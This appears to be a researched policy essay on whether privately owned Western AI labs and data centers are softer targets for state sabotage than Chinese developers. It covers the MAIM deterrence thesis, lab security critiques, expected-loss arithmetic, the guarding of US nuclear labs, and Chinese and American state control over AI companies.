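# Whether privately owned Western AI labs are softer retaliation targets than state-run rivals

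## The claim and where it comes from

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security often assume that if a Western government sabotaged a rival's AI program and the rival responded in kind, the West's AI industry would suffer more. They assume this because private companies build Western AI, while a government such as China's can protect its own program with state security. If they are right, a Western threat to retaliate against a rival's AI program may not deter anyone.

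### Labs, data centers and sabotage

An AI lab is an organization that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are Western examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. A state-run program is an AI project that a government owns or directs and its security services guard. Both depend on data centers, which are buildings full of computers. The largest ones train and run AI models and cost billions of dollars. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights hold the abilities the model has acquired, so anyone who copies them has the model.

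Sabotage of an AI program is deliberate damage or disruption, from a covert cyberattack on a lab's systems to a military strike on a data center. It may stop the lab's work altogether. If a spy steals a copy of the weights instead, the lab loses its lead but can carry on working. Much of the early evidence about weak security at Western labs concerned theft, so it only indirectly supports a claim about sabotage.

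A state that has suffered sabotage can retaliate in kind, by sabotaging the attacker's AI, or choose cross-domain retaliation, which uses a different instrument, such as sanctions or strikes on other targets. Threatening either is deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack by making the attacker expect to suffer for it. Deterrence by denial needs no such threat because the defender makes the attack likely to fail. Punishment works only if the threat is credible, meaning that the other side believes it. A defender will struggle to make a threat of mutual sabotage credible if its own AI labs are a soft target, one that an attacker can hurt badly with little effort or risk.

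### The thesis of mutual sabotage

Most of the argument about soft targets belongs to a wider debate that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, opened in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. They therefore expected great powers to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance, and each state to hold back because it expected the same treatment. They named this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes because the other could still destroy it. The thesis rests on the premise that sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, and from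 this they concluded that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the premise later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argued that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Security at most labs is "remarkably lax", and a lab in a race can hardly spare the time and effort to fix these weaknesses.

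These reasons apply to labs everywhere, and Hendrycks and Khoja did not single out Western ones. They see the shared vulnerability as useful because it restrains both sides. Anyone who calls Western labs the softer target accepts that labs are vulnerable and adds that the vulnerability is unequal. Hendrycks and Khoja also insisted that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because a state sabotages a project that threatens it, whether or not anyone has attacked first. Weak Western threats to retaliate would therefore not undermine the basic logic of MAIM, but they would change who fares worse once sabotage begins.

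### Who first called Western labs badly protected

The best-known early statement came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He had written an internal memo criticizing the company's security, and OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In June 2024 he published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* he wrote that the leading American labs compared their security with that of other startups, when they should be preparing for the full force of China's Ministry of State Security. He wanted to protect the model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical insights that let a lab train better models. Google DeepMind, which he guessed had the best security of any lab, had rated itself that year at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

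Aschenbrenner tied the weakness to private ownership in two ways. First, a lab that accepted a 10 percent slowdown for the sake of security might lose ground to other labs, even though the country would gain if all of them accepted it. Second, only a government has the legal power to vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a crash effort by a private lab, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its first priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the odds down to single digits.

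That estimate is one anonymous person's judgment. Aschenbrenner also admitted that the US government has an imperfect security record, and he praised quantitative trading firms, which are private, for keeping secrets that a competitor could learn in an hour's conversation. Private ownership alone, then, does not make a company careless. He worried about labs racing each other while facing an attacker as strong as a major state.

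Nearly all of this concerned theft. In a later chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner forecast some form of government-led AI project by 2027 or 2028 and wrote one sentence saying that the country would have to protect its data centers from sabotage or outright attack.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers behind Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, wrote about sabotage at much greater length. They had already reported insiders' complaints about lab security in March 2024, a few months before Aschenbrenner's essays. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured an AI data center with former special forces operators. They estimated that the facility was worth about $2 billion. One operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of the site, and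 the site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year.

The startling ratio of cost to damage rests on two people's spoken estimates about one unnamed site. Harris and Harris blacked out the details for good reason, but outsiders therefore cannot check them. They also said that cheap, simple additions to the building could block the least expensive versions of the attack, which suggests that some of the vulnerability comes from neglect and could be fixed quickly.

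When Perrigo covered the Harrises' study for TIME magazine in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an OpenAI spokesperson told him that its claims about the company, which came from interviews with lab insiders, "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed with the Harrises on the larger point. He noted that criminal gangs had broken into the chipmaker Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far more capable.

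Harris and Harris also recommended that the United States actively delay China's progress toward superintelligence. Doing so would invite retaliation against the facilities they had found cheap to disable.

Other writers have since repeated the charge. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins by stating that AI companies are a long way from "state-proof security" and credits Aschenbrenner with making the point earlier. David Feith, in an essay for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, imagines a crisis over Taiwan in which China exploits both an AI model stolen from an American lab and Chinese-made equipment inside American data centers.

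These writers draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Harris and Harris cite Aschenbrenner and mention private correspondence with Hendrycks. They, Aschenbrenner and the LessWrong author all refer to the same study of model-weight security by RAND, an American research organization, which grades protection on a five-level scale. Most of the firsthand evidence in these texts comes from interviews and site visits in the United States before the spring of 2025.

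### The argument in five steps

Set out in order, the reasoning that leads from lax security to empty threats runs as follows.

1. Private companies build the West's most advanced AI, while its rivals' AI is state-run.
2. Private labs in open societies are easier for an attacker to reach than state-run programs, and less well protected.
3. The same act of sabotage therefore costs the West more than it costs a rival.
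4. In an exchange of like for like, the rival comes out ahead.
5. A rival that expects to come out ahead does not believe Western threats to retaliate in kind, and those threats fail to deter it.

None of the writers above states all five. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the clearest statement on ownership. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, he treats China and the United States as unified actors for simplicity, but remarks that this is "somewhat accurate" for China, whereas in the United States many independent companies make key decisions. He expects Washington to take a more active role. Harris and Harris also see signs of a nationally coordinated Chinese effort, but the Chinese developers they name are companies. They relay reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports and that local officials warned off headhunters.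 Those reports describe a company under close state watch rather than a state-run program.

The claim that Western labs are less well protected has the most support, but the evidence covers only the Western side. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises give reasons to think that American labs could not withstand a determined state, but they offer no comparable evidence about Chinese labs. Aschenbrenner does compare private with public, but only today's American startups with a future American government project. Even if that comparison is sound, it doesn't show whether a Chinese lab would be harder for an American agency to sabotage than an American lab would be for a Chinese agency.

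The third step, about losses, has the same gap. Harris and Harris report an estimate of six months or more of lost work for an American data center, but without a matching figure for a Chinese one, nobody can say which side loses more.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI as of 2025. If a round of mutual sabotage set American labs back eight months and Chinese labs two, the American lead would disappear. If it set both back eight months, the lead would stay at six months. The fourth step, that the rival comes out ahead, depends on the difference between the two sides' losses, so it can fail even if American labs are as exposed as their critics say.

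Harris and Harris come closest to asserting that fourth step. They describe a sequence in which an American lab gets close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, deniably sabotages the lab and passes the stolen technology to its own companies. They write that this would leave an American adversary "decisively ahead", and some former National Security Agency officers told them it was the most likely outcome of the current course. But in that sequence China acts first and the United States never responds. China's lead also depends largely on theft, which lets it keep progressing while the American lab is stalled. The outcome could be different if a Western attack started the exchange, both sides sabotaged each other and no model was stolen.

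Nobody in this group argues outright for the last step, that rivals will disbelieve Western threats to retaliate in kind. Harris and Harris discuss retaliation, but their concern is attribution, the ability to tell who carried out an attack. They want security good enough to make attacks traceable, so that an attacker has reason to fear a response. In their view, a Western threat is weak when the attacker can hide, and it would be just as weak if the government owned every American lab.

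Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about credibility mostly weigh against the claim. They question whether China could credibly threaten to sabotage American AI, given that the United States might escalate in response, and they list a prior commitment to "massive retaliation" among Washington's options. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner wants nuclear deterrence to cover strikes on American data centers. Such threats could deter a rival even if it were confident that its own AI program would fare better in an exchange of sabotage, because the United States might retaliate against something else the rival values.

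## What makes one target softer than another

A rival might leave a poorly guarded lab alone for reasons such as the risk of a wider American response, so weak guarding alone does not make a lab a soft target. Softness has five parts, and a lab can be soft in some and hard in others.

### The five parts

- Exposure is how easily an attacker can find and reach the target.
- Protection is how likely the defenses are to stop an attack that reaches it.
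- Recovery is how quickly and cheaply the owner can restore what the attack destroyed.
- Value is how much the owner loses while the target is out of action.
- Response is what the attacker must fear afterward from the owner's government or its allies.

The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon (DHS, 2010) divides the consequences of an event into four types: human, economic, mission and psychological. For a lab in a race, damage to its mission through lost research time could matter more than the repair bill.

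DHS counts fast recovery as a possible deterrent, along with the threat of punishment and strong defenses, because attackers may conclude that the damage will not have the strategic effect they want. DHS had terrorist groups in mind, but a state that wants to slow a rival for a year has the same reason not to attack a site that would be running again in a week.

Data centers in the Persian Gulf show that a target can have some of these properties without the others. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, suffered damage soon afterward, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) calls many of the region's data centers soft targets because missiles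 and drones can easily damage them.

The data inside such buildings can be much harder to destroy. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. Copies do not replace the building or its chips, though, and each extra copy of an AI lab's model weights is one more that a spy could steal. A lab that prepares for sabotage this way therefore becomes a little softer to theft.

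Burying a data center protects it better but takes longer. Larry Hall, whose company sells converted bunkers, told Jones that building underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building on the surface. AI companies could probably afford that. Hall also estimated that an underground site would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground, and a company racing its competitors may find that delay harder to accept. Underground sites are also more complicated to maintain and expand.

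Governments can protect a building without burying it. Jesse Marks, a writer Jones quotes, argues that a data center is no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than an oil refinery or a desalination plant. Gulf states have long defended refineries and desalination plants as critical infrastructure, and he asks whether they will defend data centers the same way or treat them as "commercial real estate outside the security perimeter". On this view, much of a target's softness depends on whether a government chooses to defend it, which is separate from who owns it. Attackers struck Saudi Aramco, the kingdom's oil company, even though it is state-owned.

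A speaker quoted in Bisnow, a property news outlet, said data centers are also soft because an attacker can wreck one without killing many civilians. A government is more likely to escalate over deaths than over ruined machinery, so an attacker may expect a milder response. Iran was already under attack, so it also had less to lose by striking than a state at peace would have.

### Expected loss

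Exposure and protection together determine the chance that an attack succeeds. Value and recovery determine what a successful attack costs. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives the expected loss:

Expected loss = chance of success × value lost

Suppose two hypothetical sites are each worth 1 unit a day to their owners. An attack on Site A has an 80 percent chance of success and would stop work for 30 days, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 30 = 24 units. An attack on Site B has only a 30 percent chance of success but would stop work for 300 days, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 300 = 90 units. Although Site B is much better guarded, the expected loss from an attack on it is nearly four times as large.

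Site B's owner could reduce the loss to 24 units by cutting the attacker's chance of success from 30 percent to 8 percent. Cutting the repair time from 300 days to 80 would have the same effect without any change to the guards. A lab that cannot keep out a determined state may therefore gain more from spare equipment than from tighter security.

This follows common practice in risk analysis. According to the IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)*, which repeats the DHS wording for the drilling industry, analysts usually measure vulnerability to deliberate attack as the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds. In the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a committee of outside experts accepted dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequences as a suitable framework. Expected loss, as defined here, combines vulnerability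 with consequences and leaves out threat, the chance of an attack.

The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* contains a formula that includes threat. It multiplies the probability that an attacker uses a particular biological agent by the expected damage if that happens, then adds the results for all agents. Multiplying by the probability of an attack can also reverse the ranking of Sites A and B. Suppose a rival expects only a diplomatic protest if it hits Site A but fears severe retaliation if it hits Site B, so the chance that it will try is 50 percent at Site A and 10 percent at Site B. Site A's expected loss is then 0.5 × 24 = 12 units and Site B's is 0.1 × 90 = 9, so the rival's fear of retaliation has made the better guarded site the safer one to own.

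Averages leave out some things an attacker would care about. An attack leaves Site B unharmed seven times out of ten, so a rival that needs a sure result in a crisis might prefer Site A, even though the damage there would be smaller. Site A also recovers quickly, so the rival could hit it again. In ten attempts over 300 days, at 24 units each, the owner would lose 240 units if the defenses never improved and nobody hit back.

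Attackers also adapt to better protection in one place by waiting, committing more resources, changing their method or choosing another target. DHS calls this "threat shifting." A rival planning retaliation in kind would look for the softest Western lab worth hitting, so that lab's security would matter more than the average across Western labs.

Most of what Aschenbrenner and others wrote about lax American security concerns how likely an attack is to succeed. An attack that is likely to succeed can still cause a modest expected loss if the lab recovers quickly, and of those writers only the Harrises reported a repair time.

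### Ownership, openness and secrecy

The claim that private Western labs are softer targets than state-run programs also combines ownership, openness and state secrecy, which can vary separately. Ownership is whether a company or a government holds the property. Openness is how freely people, money and information move in the surrounding society, which affects how easily a foreigner can take a job at the lab, invest in a supplier or read about a new building in the local newspaper. State secrecy means that the government classifies the work, vets the people who do it, inspects the premises and can prosecute leakers.

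A typical Western AI lab is private, operates in an open society and works mostly outside state secrecy. A state-run program in a closed society differs in all three ways, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. Other kinds of organization combine these traits differently.

| Organization | Owner | Society | State secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western AI lab | Private | Open | Mostly no |
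| US nuclear weapons laboratory | Government, with a contractor running it | Open | Yes |
| Arms maker with a security clearance | Private | Open | Yes, for classified work |
| Public university's computing center | Public | Open | Usually no |
| Private company in a closed society | Private | Closed | Varies |

The American nuclear weapons complex depends heavily on contractors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), the government owns the eight main sites, and contractors operate them under the supervision of a Department of Energy agency. In fiscal year 2023 the complex employed 62,465 people, only around 2,000 of whom worked for the federal government. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia National Laboratories. Two universities and the Battelle Memorial Institute jointly run Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bombs.

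Even the armed guards at US nuclear weapons sites work for contractors. A subcontractor supplied the guards at Los Alamos, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Generic Safeguards and Security Information* (2017). In *Nuclear Security* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted more than 2,000 contract guards at six sites with weapons-grade material.

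The government sets the standard that these guards must meet. A classified document specifies the size and abilities of the attacking force that each site must be ready to fight off. The contractor writes a plan that identifies the site's weaknesses and defenses, and federal staff at or near the site oversee its daily security. According to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, the department sets the requirements and each site decides how to meet them.

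In 2009 the Department of Energy considered making its contract guards federal employees, but decided that the change would be costly and would improve security little, if at all. The department was judging its own arrangements and had money to save, but GAO also thought that either system could work if well managed. Using contractors did cause one problem, a 44-day strike in 2007 by guards at the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles warheads. GAO warned that strikes could create security weaknesses.

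A change of operator at two of the laboratories offers a rough test of whether it matters who runs them. The University of California, a public body, managed Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore from their founding until companies it had formed with private engineering firms took over the contracts. Some staff blamed the new contracts for various problems. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) found many of the worst problems at Sandia too, although Sandia's contractor had not changed, and concluded that the new contracts were not to blame. The report examined the quality of the science, so it is only indirect evidence about security.

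The weapons laboratories, then, are protected mainly because the government demands protection, pays for it and checks the result. The same committee heard that these demands left staff less time for research, because they needed approval to take laboratory computers off the premises or to bring in visitors who lacked clearance.

The government owns all of these sites, so evidence from them cannot rule out that its ownership helps. Evidence from private arms makers can, because they work under state secrecy on their own property. A company that handles classified material must obtain a clearance, guard against disloyal insiders and accept government inspections. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a Defense Department agency oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 4,634 reviews and had 815 security violations on record. Companies reported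 most of the violations themselves, so the number reflects their honesty as well as their carelessness.

The strength of this system depends on the inspectors. In 2023 the agency had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of the facilities it was responsible for. Its officials told GAO that for every year a review was late, they found 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses. The agency asked for more staff, but by September 2025 Pentagon officials had adopted none of the options it proposed. If companies' security weakens without inspections while their ownership stays private, then much of their protection comes from outside requirements.

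These rules protect classified information, mostly against theft. An arms maker could pass every review and still have a factory that a saboteur could disable, whereas the nuclear sites must also plan for sabotage.

Public ownership by itself does not supply guards, vetting or inspectors. A public university's computing center, for example, usually has no state secrecy and exists to give researchers access. The University of California ran two weapons laboratories under federal security rules while also running ordinary campuses open to students and visitors. The laboratories were better protected because the federal government required it for weapons work.

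Private companies in closed societies are harder to judge. Amazon's data centers in the Gulf are a close example, because they are private property in monarchies that restrict the press and political opposition. Those restrictions did not stop Iranian drones from hitting them. According to Egypt Independent, the United States responded by attacking a data center in Iran, which is also a closed society. Data centers can be as large as a city block, so they are hard for any government to hide.

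Openness probably matters more to covert sabotage, which may depend on an employee, a supplier or a front company. Strikes during an open war are weak evidence about such sabotage. Amazon is also a foreign company in the Gulf, so a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, operating in its own country under close government watch, would be a better test.

### Private, open or unregulated

Western labs might be softer targets because they are private, because they operate in open societies, or because nobody has yet required more protection. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

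If private ownership makes a lab a softer target, a government takeover would make the lab safer even with the same staff and rules. Government agencies would also suffer fewer successful attacks than companies with similar things to guard. That second prediction may be wrong, since hackers have broken into government agencies too. The weapons laboratories also weigh against the ownership explanation, because contractors run and guard them.

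If a society's openness makes its labs softer targets, nationalizing a lab in California would do little to protect it. The lab would still hire from the same international pool of researchers, buy from the same suppliers and have the same newspapers nearby. Likewise, a private lab in China would be about as hard to reach as a state-run one. Clearances and visitor controls can close off part of an open society, but they hinder the easy collaboration that helps researchers work quickly.

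If the cause is a lack of requirements, the weakness should shrink once a government sets a standard and enforces it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Brianna Rosen, a former White House official quoted alongside her, listed measures like those in a weapons laboratory, such as cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting which employees can see sensitive information. Both comments come from a Financial Times investigation into OpenAI's and Anthropic's defenses. Reuters could not independently verify the investigation, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

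Requirements of this kind hardly exist yet. According to Tam's *United States*, federal safeguards for the most advanced AI are largely voluntary, and bills that would make some of them mandatory have not become law. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Rules for a weapons laboratory go much further and specify what kind of attacker the operator must prepare for. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal regulation, contrasts AI developers, who police their own safety, with arms makers, who have Pentagon staff inside their plants. Australia's government went further in November 2026 by announcing that it would require AI companies to maintain security controls, but according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For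 Frontier AI* (2026), the announcement gave no start date.

A lack of requirements is also the only one of these causes that a Western government could remove without owning the labs or closing its society, though not quickly. The Pentagon's experience with arms makers shows that rules are much less effective when there are too few inspectors, and some protection a lab might need, such as an underground data center, would take years to build.

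## Who owns and controls AI programs in the West and in China

Private investors own most of the leading developers in China, the West's strongest rival in AI, and the government influences them through money, law and the Communist Party. The claim that Western labs are softer targets contrasts private Western companies with state-run programs elsewhere, which is mostly wrong about ownership in China.

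### Who owns the Chinese developers

DeepSeek's ownership is the best documented. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, and paid for it from the fund's profits. In November 2026 he held 67.4 percent, down from 81.65 percent in June, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic own smaller stakes in their companies.

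Liang's share fell because DeepSeek raised roughly 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, partly from the state. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* lists the state-owned telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the new shareholders, along with private firms such as Tencent. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* put the state-owned portion of the money at 27 percent, with about $150 million coming from a national AI investment fund. At the reported valuation of about 608 billion yuan, that portion would buy less than 5 percent of the company.

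Even a small stake can give the state influence, however. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. Similar terms at DeepSeek would give officials a say in its decisions, although Liang could still outvote them.

None of the other leading developers is a state-owned enterprise either. Alibaba and Xiaomi are listed on stock exchanges, while ByteDance and Moonshot grew on venture capital. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, comes closest to having a public origin because it began as a spinoff of Tsinghua University. Luong (2026) noted this in *Two Loops*, written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies.

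Chinese AI developers depend on the government more than their ownership suggests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported jointly in November that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. The committees concluded that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing." Developers that need this help to cover their losses have reason to listen to the government. This applies less to Alibaba, which can pay for much of its AI from its other businesses.

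### Who owns the data centers

Companies also own much of the computing power. DeepSeek used a cluster of Nvidia chips that High-Flyer had bought before American export controls took effect in 2022. The major Chinese cloud providers Luong lists are companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The state owns part of the industry outright through China Mobile and China Telecom, which also run data centers.

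The Chinese government has more say over where data centers go and what is inside them. In 2022 it approved a national computing network to steer new data centers toward designated hubs, several of them in western regions with cheap power. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, all of which have hubs, have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, according to Luong. Regulators have also told new data center projects that received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two Reuters sources cited in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026).

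Some of China's AI computing is done abroad. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the U.S.-China commission's 2026 annual report found that Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips remotely in data centers in third countries, including Malaysia. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop this. China's security services cannot guard a data center in Malaysia as they could one in Guizhou, so part of the supposedly state-run program has been running under another government's protection.

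### The state's powers over private companies

Beijing's strongest powers come from law. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes rules that apply to both private and state-owned companies.

| Rule or policy | Date | What it gives the state |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | 2017 | Help from all organizations and citizens with intelligence work |
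| National Cybersecurity Law | 2017 | Companies' cooperation with the security services |
| Military-civil fusion | National priority since 2017 | Military access to commercial advances |
| Rules on algorithms and generative AI | 2022 and 2023 | Control over political content, and access to training data and model weights |

Developers must also register AI products meant for the public and pass a security assessment before releasing them. Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse a request from the party, but he mentions "practical friction" that slows the military's use of commercial technology. The party can therefore demand more help than the military has received so far.

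The Chinese Communist Party's constitution also requires a party unit in any organization with three or more party members, which covers any large private firm. In a private company, the unit's formal job is to promote party policy and see that the firm obeys the law, while managers run the business.

Some of the evidence about these ties comes from the US government. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which both now own shares in DeepSeek, to its list of Chinese military companies. A House select committee report from the same year found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company on the Pentagon's list, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. CyberScoop reported that the committee also placed DeepSeek in a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou.

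Appearing on the list does not prove that the military runs a company. The Pentagon put Xiaomi on an earlier version in January 2021 and removed it that May, after a federal judge ruled against the decision. The committee found that DeepSeek relies on state-linked infrastructure and local support, which is common among large Chinese firms.

### Is there a secret Chinese program?

China does have a program that resembles the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb, but it is for making chips. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China was trying to build a largely self-sufficient chip industry in this way, with Huawei coordinating factories and equipment makers. He testified that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI),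 meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas.

Other public findings support the view that Beijing directs AI broadly and leaves the development to competing companies. Luong calls the approach "state-directed open AI." Officials set goals for adoption and fund them, and most Chinese labs publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which is close to the opposite of state secrecy. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes the competition among these companies as brutal. A government running a single central program would have little reason to let a half-dozen developers spend scarce chips on rival models.

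The five headline findings in the House committees' November report cover American companies' use of Chinese models, the models' low prices, copying from American models, Beijing's strategy for spreading its own models, and the security risks. None concerns a secret program, but the committees were investigating Chinese AI in the American economy, not looking for hidden laboratories. They also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may know more than they published.

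According to UA.News, the U.S.-China commission found that China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. Buying chips is a much smaller effort than building a hidden rival to DeepSeek, but it shows that some state AI work, such as military projects, takes place outside the companies.

Chan's evidence is limited because national plans such as the 2017 AI strategy are good evidence of Beijing's public goals, but officials would leave a covert program out of them. The better reasons to doubt that one exists are practical. The commission judged that China still has far less computing power than the United States, and a secret program large enough to compete would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them. Beijing also has less need for one, since it can demand model weights from private developers, and most of them publish weights that it can download. A small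 secret effort remains possible, but a large one would be harder to hide and would hurt the labs that are keeping China close to the frontier.

### Russia and Iran

In Russia, the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the private technology company Yandex both develop their own AI models, but neither competes with the leading American or Chinese labs. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot otherwise compete.

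Iran has no developer near the frontier either, although the United States attacked a data center there during the 2026 war. An enemy might attack state-linked facilities to weaken Iran's government or military, but threatening to set back frontier AI would have little effect on either country, because neither has much of it to lose.

### Who controls the American labs

American AI companies are privately owned, though more of their shares are now publicly traded. Google and Meta have long been on the stock market, and Anthropic joined them in November 2026. The federal government's clearest formal tie to these companies is as a customer. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The contracts are for services and give the Pentagon no ownership of the labs.

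The government's main attempt to influence how the labs manage safety is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release, but companies could choose whether to take part. On September 29 he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a single page of promises.

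The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behavior, set up internal teams to make sure the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have an independent committee of each board review the results. The pact has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump described it as "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

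At a December 3 meeting with officials, the accord's signatories agreed to deadlines for carrying it out. They are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The companies said only that they "will aim" to hold the board reviews by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

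Even if every company meets these deadlines, the accord will do little to make labs harder targets. Its checks cover what the models might do, such as hacking into other systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They do not require spare equipment, guards or defenses against a hostile state. Outside auditors looking for misbehaving models may still find security weaknesses.

Washington has two other ways to influence the companies. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how to hold the companies accountable under existing liability laws.

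Informal pressure can be stronger than any of this. The best recent example involves Nvidia, whose chips most American labs depend on. Its board unanimously fired chief executive Jensen Huang in November 2026 and then ruled out his return. After 11 days it reinstated him, again unanimously, saying it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government." Trump later told CNBC that he had felt very strongly about bringing Huang back, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The board may have had its own reasons for changing its mind, but the episode makes it hard to describe the most important American AI companies as independent of the state.

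### One actor or many

Delaney describes an American industry in which many companies make the key decisions. That is fair, but in several ways the description also fits China, which he thinks behaves roughly as one actor. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft survey of policy up to May 2026, finds that Beijing coordinates more actively than Washington, but it also describes the Chinese industry as more spread out than the American one.

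According to Chan, Chinese policymakers mainly want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was still pursuing AGI. State investors bought into the company anyway. If China were one actor in AI development, its best-known lab would probably not have a goal of its own. Remler would answer that the party tolerates Liang's goal because it can redirect him whenever it wants, and the laws Remler cites support that.

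The single-actor model works better for decisions about sabotage, in both countries. Governments and their intelligence services, not companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek, decide whether the United States attacks a Chinese data center and whether China strikes back. The countries differ in what the government can then require of its companies. Beijing could order a private lab to move its work, share its model or accept officials on its premises, and the lab could hardly refuse. Washington would have to rely on contracts, persuasion, emergency powers or new laws, and companies could challenge it in court.

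The main difference between Western and Chinese AI labs is therefore how closely the state directs them, not whether they are privately owned, though close direction does not mean that Chinese officials manage research from day to day. If private ownership made a lab a soft target, DeepSeek would be about as soft as OpenAI. Anyone who thinks China's labs are safer has to show that Beijing uses its control to protect them, and most of the powers Remler lists give the state access to a company's technology without requiring it to guard the company's buildings.

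## Buildings, power and supply chains

Close state direction does little to hide a large data center. The buildings that train the most capable models are about as easy to spot in Inner Mongolia as in Texas. The two sides differ more in their ability to reach each other's data centers with weapons, and in what each must buy from the other to keep its own running.

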